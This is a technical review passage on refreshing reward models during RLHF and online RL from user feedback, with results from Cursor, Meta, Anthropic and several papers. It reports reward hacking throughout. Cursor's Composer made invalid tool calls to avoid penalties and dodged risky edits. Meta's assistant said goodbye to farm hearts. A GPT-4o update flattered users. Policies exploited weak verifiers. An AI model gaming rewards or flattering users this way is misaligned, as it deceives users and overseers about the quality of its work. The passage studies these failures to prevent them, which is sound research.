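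Son and colleagues apply this weighting to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and call their version non-stationary DPO. DPO replaces r with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so a response's score measures how much more likely the policy has become to write it.

They tested it on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with artificial drift. In one dataset, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from another afterwards. In a second, they moved gradually from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The test was whether the trained model ranked unseen pairs by current preferences:

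- When the change was recent and affected most pairs, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that ignore time.
- On the survey data, it scored over 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt instead did not help much.
- When preferences stayed the same, it matched ordinary DPO.

In a small synthetic test, discarding comparisons older than a fixed age worked about as well in the end, but learning was slower and the results depended more on the cut-off.

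These results show that discounting works when drift is strong, but real drift may be harder to handle. In one group of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a team would not normally know. They also trained once on stored data, so they did not test the method in a loop that keeps collecting comparisons. Discounting helps little when old labels are still valid, as Meta's seem to have been. Adding newer batches to Meta's old ones raised accuracy on the combined data from 65.2% to 74.6%.

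### Training on live user signals

Companies with many users can also take rewards from what those users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

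$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. If users become less patient and p falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the expected reward for the same suggestion drops from +0.05 to −0.05, even though nobody has edited the reward function.

Policy gradient methods need data from the current policy, so Cursor has to deploy each new version before it can train the next one. Deploying a version and collecting its data takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they did not want.

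Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. A cycle takes about five hours. In live tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

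Composer also exploited two loopholes during training. The system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced such calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Engineers noticed this while monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward function to stabilise that rate.

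Cursor's frequent updates depend on quick feedback, which usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. As agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, but they will be judging a more complete piece of work each time. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on users' corrections and repeated requests, and a separate server extracts the training signals so that users do not have to wait.

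Other companies first train a reward model to predict how users will react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emojis that users can give to an assistant's messages. They trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on predicted hearts and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Each training iteration took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs.

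| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase in hearts amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages, while about 2,100 more of those messages contained "bye".

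The reward model had looked reliable beforehand because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the assistant. But none of those versions had trained directly on predicted hearts, so the correlation did not show whether the scores would stay reliable under optimisation. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a lower weight and left a full solution to future work. Retraining on newer reactions might not solve it, because users actually gave the most heavily optimised version more hearts.

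The team behind Meta's chat characters decided not to use such signals as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip clarifying questions and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, which favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The share of positive reactions differs between kinds of conversation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. The team uses such reward models only to help choose which of several generated responses become training examples.

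OpenAI trained an April 2025 update of GPT-4o with an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. This was an early assessment. The ratings were probably not the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

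The update had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small live test had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Three days after completing the release, the company began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

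## Replacing the reward model between rounds of RLHF

Teams that collect comparisons in batches replace the reward model once per batch and keep it fixed in between. At each replacement they must decide what to carry over from earlier rounds, and in simulations a poor choice can cancel the benefit of the new labels.

### One refresh and its three choices

Each round of iterated RLHF follows the batched cycle of labelling, reward model training and policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, identify three choices in the last two steps:

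| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The latest batch; all batches pooled; a sample from all batches, no larger than one batch |
| Reward function for training the policy | The latest reward model; the average score of all reward models so far; the lowest of their scores; a single network with their averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The supervised model from before any RLHF; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights |

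Pooling makes reward model training take longer each round. Averaging scores, or taking the lowest, requires running every earlier reward model during policy training, while a network with averaged weights takes no more compute to run than a single model.

### Anthropic's reason for refreshing

In an early large-scale example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used for training gave higher scores than the other.

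Bai and colleagues blamed this on a shortage of comparisons between very good responses, so they used their best policies to generate new responses for crowdworkers to compare. They mixed these comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. They called this "iterated online RLHF", although they trained a new policy each round instead of continuing to train the last one.

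Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the new data, but the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A second experiment removed both advantages by training two models with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One model used only the original dataset. The other used a third from the original dataset, a third from responses that an early reward model had picked out of several candidates, and a third from the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers again preferred the model trained on the mixture. Newer comparisons therefore improved the assistant more than the same number of old ones, though the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the repeated rounds.

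The final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of test pairs from the original dataset, 70% of pairs with selected responses, and 67% of pairs from the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better responses, which are harder to tell apart. Lower accuracy on the newest batch therefore does not prove that updating the reward model has failed.

The researchers also worried that RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. Annotators have little to compare when a policy gives nearly the same answer twice. As a partial remedy, they gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once, from different rounds and points in training.

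More rounds do not supply information that the labelling question leaves out. For harmlessness, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

### Which comparisons and reward models to keep

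Wolf and colleagues used small models so they could repeat the whole process many times. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated judge to label the comparisons and score the finished policies.

Each run had four rounds, each with 6,000 steps of PPO and comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Most configurations had eight random seeds, but the one that used only the latest comparisons and reward model and restarted from the supervised model had four because of limited compute. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, and scoring the results with the judge took another 18 hours.

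With pooled comparisons and a restarted policy, the gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed with each round. The judge also gave the policies higher scores at a given KL divergence from the supervised model. Gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

The judge's scores improved most at high KL divergence. In the first round, they collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive beyond that point with all three ways of choosing comparisons. Pooling gave the best scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from all batches did slightly better than using only the latest one.

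By the fourth round, the pool contained four times as many comparisons as either alternative, so its advantage may come mainly from volume. But newer comparisons also helped by themselves, because the reward model trained on only the latest batch had no more data in round four than in round one, yet policies trained against it no longer collapsed. Pooling is the better default for a team that already has the old labels, unless people's preferences have changed, a case the experiment didn't test because its simulated judge's preferences stayed fixed.

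Combining reward models was less useful than pooling the comparisons. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging scores nor averaging weights did clearly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better, and by round four both methods did almost as well as pooling the comparisons.

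### Where the next policy starts

Restarting the policy from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average score from the judge did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies improved every round with the same method of choosing comparisons. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly.

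The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests one reason. Let ρ be the supervised model, and let r₁ and r₂ be the reward models of two successive rounds. If the second round starts from the first round's policy π₁ and the penalty measures distance from that policy, then

$$\pi_2(y)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y)\,e^{r_2(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\rho(y)\,e^{(r_1(y)+r_2(y))/\beta}$$

The old reward model's scores are still in the exponent. Suppose the supervised model writes two equally good answers equally often, and the old reward model, r₁, wrongly scores one of them 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the first round's policy writes that answer 88% of the time. The refreshed reward model, r₂, correctly scores the two answers equally, so a policy that continues from the first round stays at 88%, while one that restarts from the supervised model stays at 50%. r₂ would undo the error in the continued policy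 only if it were wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Real training stops short of this optimum, and Wolf and colleagues also blame the continued policy's falling entropy.

Restarting discards what the previous policy learned correctly and limits the final policy to the progress of a single round. Continuing from the current policy can also work. Ackermann and colleagues did this after each refresh, and the policy's win rate kept rising. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in most experiments, compared with 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues. The reward scales may differ, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable, but Wolf and colleagues' much weaker penalty probably let the policies in their four-round experiments overoptimise further before each refresh. Wolf and colleagues stress the importance of stopping each round early when it starts from anything other than the supervised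 model.

### Abilities lost between rounds

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its Llama 2 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from the latest versions to keep the reward models accurate. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and normalised their scores to balance them against the KL penalty.

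The first versions used rejection sampling instead of PPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it. Up to version 3, the answers came only from the preceding version. Version 3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem.

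According to the paper, each new version was trained from the base model, so version 3 probably did not inherit its weakness at rhyming through its weights. The training data is a more likely cause, if the answers from version 2 contained few good rhymes. Restarting from the base model therefore does not protect every ability when the previous policy generates the next one's training data.

The team checked for regressions in several ways. It held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set. It also scored new versions with a reward model trained on public datasets, which might not share the weaknesses of the team's own reward models. The two kinds of reward model did not diverge, possibly because of the repeated updates. In each new round of annotation, the team sampled responses from both the new version and the previous one, which provided a human comparison of the two without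 extra annotation.

RLHF also changed the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For one RLHF version, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers per prompt. The team concluded that it had to readjust the temperature as the model changed.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

A reward model can match the judge's average score and still be wrong about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on policy training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores. Every 300 training steps, the policy answered 2,000 unseen prompts, and both the reward model and the judge scored the answers. After rescaling each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, they computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

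$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(p,p')+\mathbb{E}\,k(q,q')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(p,q)$$

Here p and p′ are random scores from the reward model, q and q′ are random scores from the judge, and the kernel k is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. If the two distributions are identical, the three terms cancel. The MMD rose at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first round.

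The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the judge's and the reward model's score distributions can miss serious errors because it ignores which response received which score. If the judge gives answer A a score of +1 and answer B a score of −1, and the reward model does the reverse, the distributions are identical and the MMD is zero. In the fourth round, reward models trained on only the latest batch had a consistently low MMD, although pooling batches produced better policies. Engineers who use MMD to check a new reward model should also measure whether it ranks responses in the same order as the judge.

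The simulation leaves out the fatigue and changes of mind that affect human labellers. The same simulated judge also supplies both the labels and the final scores, so a policy that exploits the judge's weaknesses would look successful. The models are very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that policy size does not affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but in their own experiments a larger reward model changed how well some options worked. Their results on pooling and restarting are easier to trust than those on combining reward models, because Anthropic also mixed old and new comparisons and trained a new policy each round.

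### Reward models that agree only on the test set

A new reward model can match the old one's test accuracy and still train the policy to behave differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same data for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, again with different seeds. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

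Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed much less on new outputs than on the test set. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy with RLHF made their rankings of its outputs diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The test set contains the kind of responses that annotators compared, so the data forces the models to agree on it. The pretraining seed has more influence on how they score the unfamiliar responses of a trained policy.

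Replacing the reward model could change what the policy learns even if the old and new models differed only in their random seed. Before switching, engineers can score new outputs from the current policy with both models and inspect the responses that the models rank differently. Nie and colleagues describe one such disagreement, about the twelfth version of Meta's chat model, as a critical warning.

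Averaging several reward models reduces the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then measured how often a still larger reward model ranked the chosen summary above the original policy's. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. Wolf and colleagues started every reward model in their simulated rounds from the same pretrained network, which may be why averaging helped so little at the smaller size.

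Taking the median or lowest score also requires a common zero point for each prompt, because otherwise a model with a low zero point would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the reward model's loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

Averaging reward models does not help when they all make the same mistake. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but training against an average of five reward models raised the share to roughly 50%. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. All five models gave higher scores to lists and longer summaries, so their agreement was not evidence that the responses were good.

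### Correcting the reward model with old labels

New labels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to refresh the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues keep the original comparisons but change how much each one counts. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and πᵢ is the current policy, a comparison gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

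If each of two responses has become twice as likely, their comparison counts four times as much. In theory, with enough data, this weighting gives the reward model that fits best on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues call the method off-policy corrected reward modelling. At each refresh they also reset the critic and optimiser, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

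In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Over three seeds, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The corrected method reached 73.6% after two refreshes but took 19% longer to run. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, between three and four points.

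A further experiment, with one seed, separated the parts of the method:

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refresh | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refreshes | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the reward model unchanged produced most of the gain from one refresh. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds in the main experiment, so this result is little evidence that reweighting the comparisons helped.

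The settings make this unsurprising. Raw weights vary enormously for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten them to

$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

This formula gives no comparison more than 1.0023 times the weight of one with w = 1. A comparison whose responses have together become 10²⁰ times less likely keeps about 96% of its weight. The refreshed reward model therefore trains on nearly the same data as before.

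Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty. Moving it once while keeping the same reward model has the same optimum as halving β, according to the formula for two successive rounds. Ackermann and colleagues also tried ordinary PPO with different values of β. The best value improved on the default but did not match the full method, so training in stages may have some advantage beyond a weaker penalty.

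Even with ideal weights, the reward model could not learn about a kind of response that is missing from the original comparisons. If the policy starts exploiting a new loophole, someone still has to label examples of it.

### Using the policy's own progress as a label

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate new comparisons without annotators. They train the policy against the current reward model, then have the old and new policies answer the same prompts. They label the new policy's answer as better and train the reward model on these pairs.

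The method assumes that training has improved the policy, which may be false if the policy has overoptimised the reward model. If the policy has learned that padding raises its score, its new answers will be longer, and training on the labels will make the next reward model prefer padding.

Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. They keep the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and stop if its win rate is below 60%. They also discard pairs in which the new answer scores more than a standard deviation below the old one. But both safeguards rely on the current reward model, so they can detect a policy that scores worse under that model, but not one that exploits its errors.

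The experiments used a policy and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each, and trained the policy with DPO instead of PPO. In the table, GPT-4 judges the policies' answers against those of a stronger model, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Three rounds of DPO, fixed reward model | 47.2% | 34.7% |
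| Two rounds of DPO, refreshed reward model | 54.1% | 38.4% |

The refreshed version did better even though it used only two thirds of the prompts for policy training. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. A different policy scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained against the refreshed reward model, compared with 42.0% when trained against the original, so the benefit was not limited to the policy that had produced the labels.

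The full method mixed the new pairs with older ones that the original reward model had labelled. Training only on the older pairs lowered the policy's scores by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Training only on the new pairs hurt the policy less but slightly weakened the reward model.

These results are good for one or two refreshes, but they do not show that further rounds would be safe. Answers on Arena-Hard grew about 24% longer between the two rounds. They may have become more complete, but a growing preference for length would also make them longer. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

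### How often to refresh

Anthropic's weekly schedule in 2022 depended on crowdworkers. Meta launched its chat model in July 2024 and then released eight more versions, roughly one a month.

A model can grade responses much faster than human annotators. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model replaces the annotators. Every few hundred training steps, the latest policy answers all the training prompts, the expert grades the answers, and a smaller reward model trains on the grades. Reinforcement learning then continues from the current policy. Results changed little across reasonable refresh intervals. In the paper's other experiments, the reward model is updated through examples in its prompt instead of further training, and is refreshed when there are signs of overoptimisation.

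Ackermann and colleagues found that refreshing the reward model every 100,000 training samples gave better policies than refreshing it more often, and that an interval of 10,000 was much worse. They suspect the cause was the critic, which they reset at each refresh and which was still inaccurate for about the first 20,000 samples. With an interval of 10,000, the policy would never have trained with an accurate critic. Teams that use a critic therefore need to leave enough time between refreshes for it to become accurate again, even if new labels arrive sooner.

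## Reward models, judges and rubrics updated inside the training loop

Between updates to its reward model, a policy can drift far from the data the model was fitted to. Some systems narrow this gap by updating the reward model, judge or rubrics at every training step. The reward then depends on the policy being trained, which adds a term to the gradient.

### The part of the gradient that training drops

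Let θ be the policy's parameters and r_θ(y) a reward that depends on them. The average reward is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r_\theta(y)$$

Both factors contain θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π = π∇log π, we can write them as

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{policy-gradient term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{drift term}}$$

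The policy-gradient term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The drift term measures how a change in the policy would change the scores. Training software normally treats each score as a constant, so it leaves out the drift term.

The drift term is sometimes zero. For example, if the reward includes the KL penalty, it contains −β log π_θ(y), and the drift term is −β E[∇log π_θ(y)]. This is zero because the expected gradient of the log-probability under the policy is zero, which is also why a baseline adds no bias.

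If a team keeps retraining a separate reward model on the policy's responses, the reward depends on the policy indirectly, through the effect of those responses on what the reward model learns. Including the drift term would push the policy towards responses that train the reward model to give it higher scores. Leaving the term out removes that direct incentive.

### Answers judged against the policy's own samples

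Suppose a judge scores each response by its probability of beating another response from the current policy. One of the two must win, and both come from the same policy, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[P(y\succ y')+P(y'\succ y)\big]=\tfrac12$$

The average reward is one half however good the policy becomes, so its full gradient is zero and the drift term exactly cancels the policy-gradient term. The policy can learn only because the software drops the drift term, leaving the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. That gradient points towards better answers.

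For example, suppose a policy writes a good answer with probability p and a bad one otherwise. A good answer always beats a bad one, and two answers of equal quality each win half the time.

| p | Score of a good answer | Score of a bad answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The policy improves a lot, but its reward curve stays flat. If the judge instead kept comparing new answers with answers from the starting policy, where p was 0.1, the average reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

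Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use the drift term to argue for fixed comparisons of this kind. Their method, ranking-based reward construction, uses a judge model to compare pairs of responses and gives each response a reward of 0.1 per win. One version ranks the responses in a group against one another. The other compares each response with anchors, which are responses from a fixed reference policy. They argue that taking anchors from the current policy would change the objective during training and make training less stable.

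The example supports only part of this argument. It shows that the objective changes and that the reward curve doesn't reflect the policy's progress. But GRPO omits the drift term whichever anchors it uses, and the gap between good and bad answers stays at 0.5 in every row of the table. A group baseline subtracts the fall in scores that both answers share, so the advantages stay correct. The changing scores would cause errors if a replay buffer stored them.

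With fixed anchors, the policy stops learning once every response beats every anchor, because all the scores are then equal. Comparing responses within the group could still tell them apart. Fixed anchors help most clearly when preferences are circular. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy judged against itself can cycle through the three indefinitely, while fixed anchors give each response a score that stays the same as the policy changes.

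The experiments show little difference between the two versions. In a ranking of eight responses the wins add up to 28, so the within-group version gives every group an average reward of 0.35, before any bonus for correct formatting. It still trained well. With an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Reward from the judge | 3B judge | 8B judge |
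|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferring the response | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |

Using fixed anchors gave a lead of one to two points on ArenaHardV2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the stable reference. But most of the improvement over the older method came from using the same judge to rank instead of score.

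### What happens to a frozen verifier

A fixed reward is easier to optimise and monitor, but the policy has the whole run to find the reward's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with rubrics for medical and science questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a verifier is a model that decides which criteria a response meets.

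Each run trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a frozen verifier, either GPT-4o-mini (the weak verifier) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong one). Within each domain, medicine or science, the runs differed only in the verifier. Three frontier models served as a reference panel for evaluation. On responses from the starting policy, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

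Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed within 15–21% | Stayed within 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The policy trained with that verifier peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way.

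The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, when the required content was merely implied, or when the response was on the right topic but did not make the right claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy increasingly exploited the same weaknesses rather than finding new kinds, so a team could look for them before training starts.

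A stronger verifier therefore prevented much of the exploitation without any updates during training, but it could not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Even with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning signal that doesn't need the panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely those responses become when the rubric is removed. Within each run, this gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. It reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, whereas the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or almost the end.

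### Cooper's two-stage update

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model after every policy step. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and is given the correct answer when it judges an answer to a mathematics problem. *Cooper* pairs it with Math-Verify, a rule-based program that extracts and checks the final answer.

The program is strict. In a test on 1,098 responses, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, but it missed 204 other correct responses, mostly because of unusual formatting. Its acceptances are therefore reliable, and Cooper builds its training pairs from them:

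1. The policy writes 16 responses to a problem. The reward model scores them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy.
2. Math-Verify checks the responses, and Cooper picks one at random from those it accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites the positive example so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the result, the assistant tries again. The rejected version is the negative example.
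4. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Cooper skips the reward model update for a problem if it cannot build a valid pair. This happens whenever Math-Verify rejects all 16 responses, so the reward model learns nothing from the hardest problems. The negative examples also never include the policy's own wrong answers, where a new exploit is most likely to appear.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with the same reward model frozen and with Math-Verify alone. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks:

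| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.91% for the Qwen run with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. In that run, the training reward climbed to nearly 1 as accuracy began to collapse around step 120. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

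Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but each update also added new labels from Math-Verify. Cooper scored only about half a point higher than Math-Verify alone on both models, which is too little to show that a learned reward model was worth adding. A comparison with a frozen reward model trained beforehand on the same kind of pairs would have shown whether the timing of the updates mattered or only their content.

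The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout the Cooper run. The frozen version scored 89.4% on the same test set, yet the policy heavily exploited it. Test accuracy therefore did not predict which reward model would fail.

### Three other ways to keep pace with the policy

Other systems also make an update at every step, but they change different parts and get their evidence from different places:

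| System | What changes | What ties it to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper | The whole reward model | A rule-based answer checker |
| R2M | The reward model's scoring head and an added attention layer | Only what the original reward model learned |
| URPO | The policy, which is also the judge | Preference rankings and checkable problems |
| ECHO | A model that writes feedback | The task's own fixed score |

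*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, in which the reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input along with each response. After each policy step, the system trains the reward model to widen the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in every group. An extra loss term sharpens differences across the whole group. Most of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute.

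No new labels enter this loop. If the reward model wrongly scores a padded answer 0.2 above a better one, and these happen to be the group's two extremes, the update increases the error. A simpler variant in the same paper shows how unpredictable this can be. It updates only the scoring head and ignores the policy's activations:

| Reward model, with GRPO | AlpacaEval 2 (Llama 3, 8B) | Reddit summaries (Pythia, 2.8B) |
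|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring head updated | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M, not trained | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating the head helped in dialogue but hurt summarisation. The full method did best on both, which suggests that much of its gain depends on the activations. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activations with random noise in a related experiment, the AlpacaEval score fell from 34.5% to 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The study lacks a control that trains the new attention layer on labelled pairs before the run and then freezes it, which would separate the benefit of the extra input from that of constant updates.

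Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, have one model do both jobs, so every policy update changes the judge as well. Each training batch mixes three kinds of data:

- Mathematics and coding problems have answers that a program can check.
- Preference data asks the model to score several responses. Its reward is Kendall's τ, which runs from 1, when it orders every pair correctly, to −1, when it gets every pair wrong.
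- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, scores them all in one prompt and uses those scores as rewards.

URPO leaves open-ended instructions out of the first 100 steps, so the model learns to judge before its judgments are used as rewards. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for GRPO with a separate frozen judge. On mathematics, URPO averaged 35.7 and GRPO averaged 32.7.

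This comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the judge, because URPO's policy trained directly on the preference data, whereas in the baseline only the separate judge did. URPO's reported score on RewardBench, a test of judging, is 85.15, against 83.55 for the separate judge. But the model with that score trained only on preference data and checkable reasoning problems, never on scores it generated itself. Its better judgment therefore came from adding the reasoning problems to the preference data.

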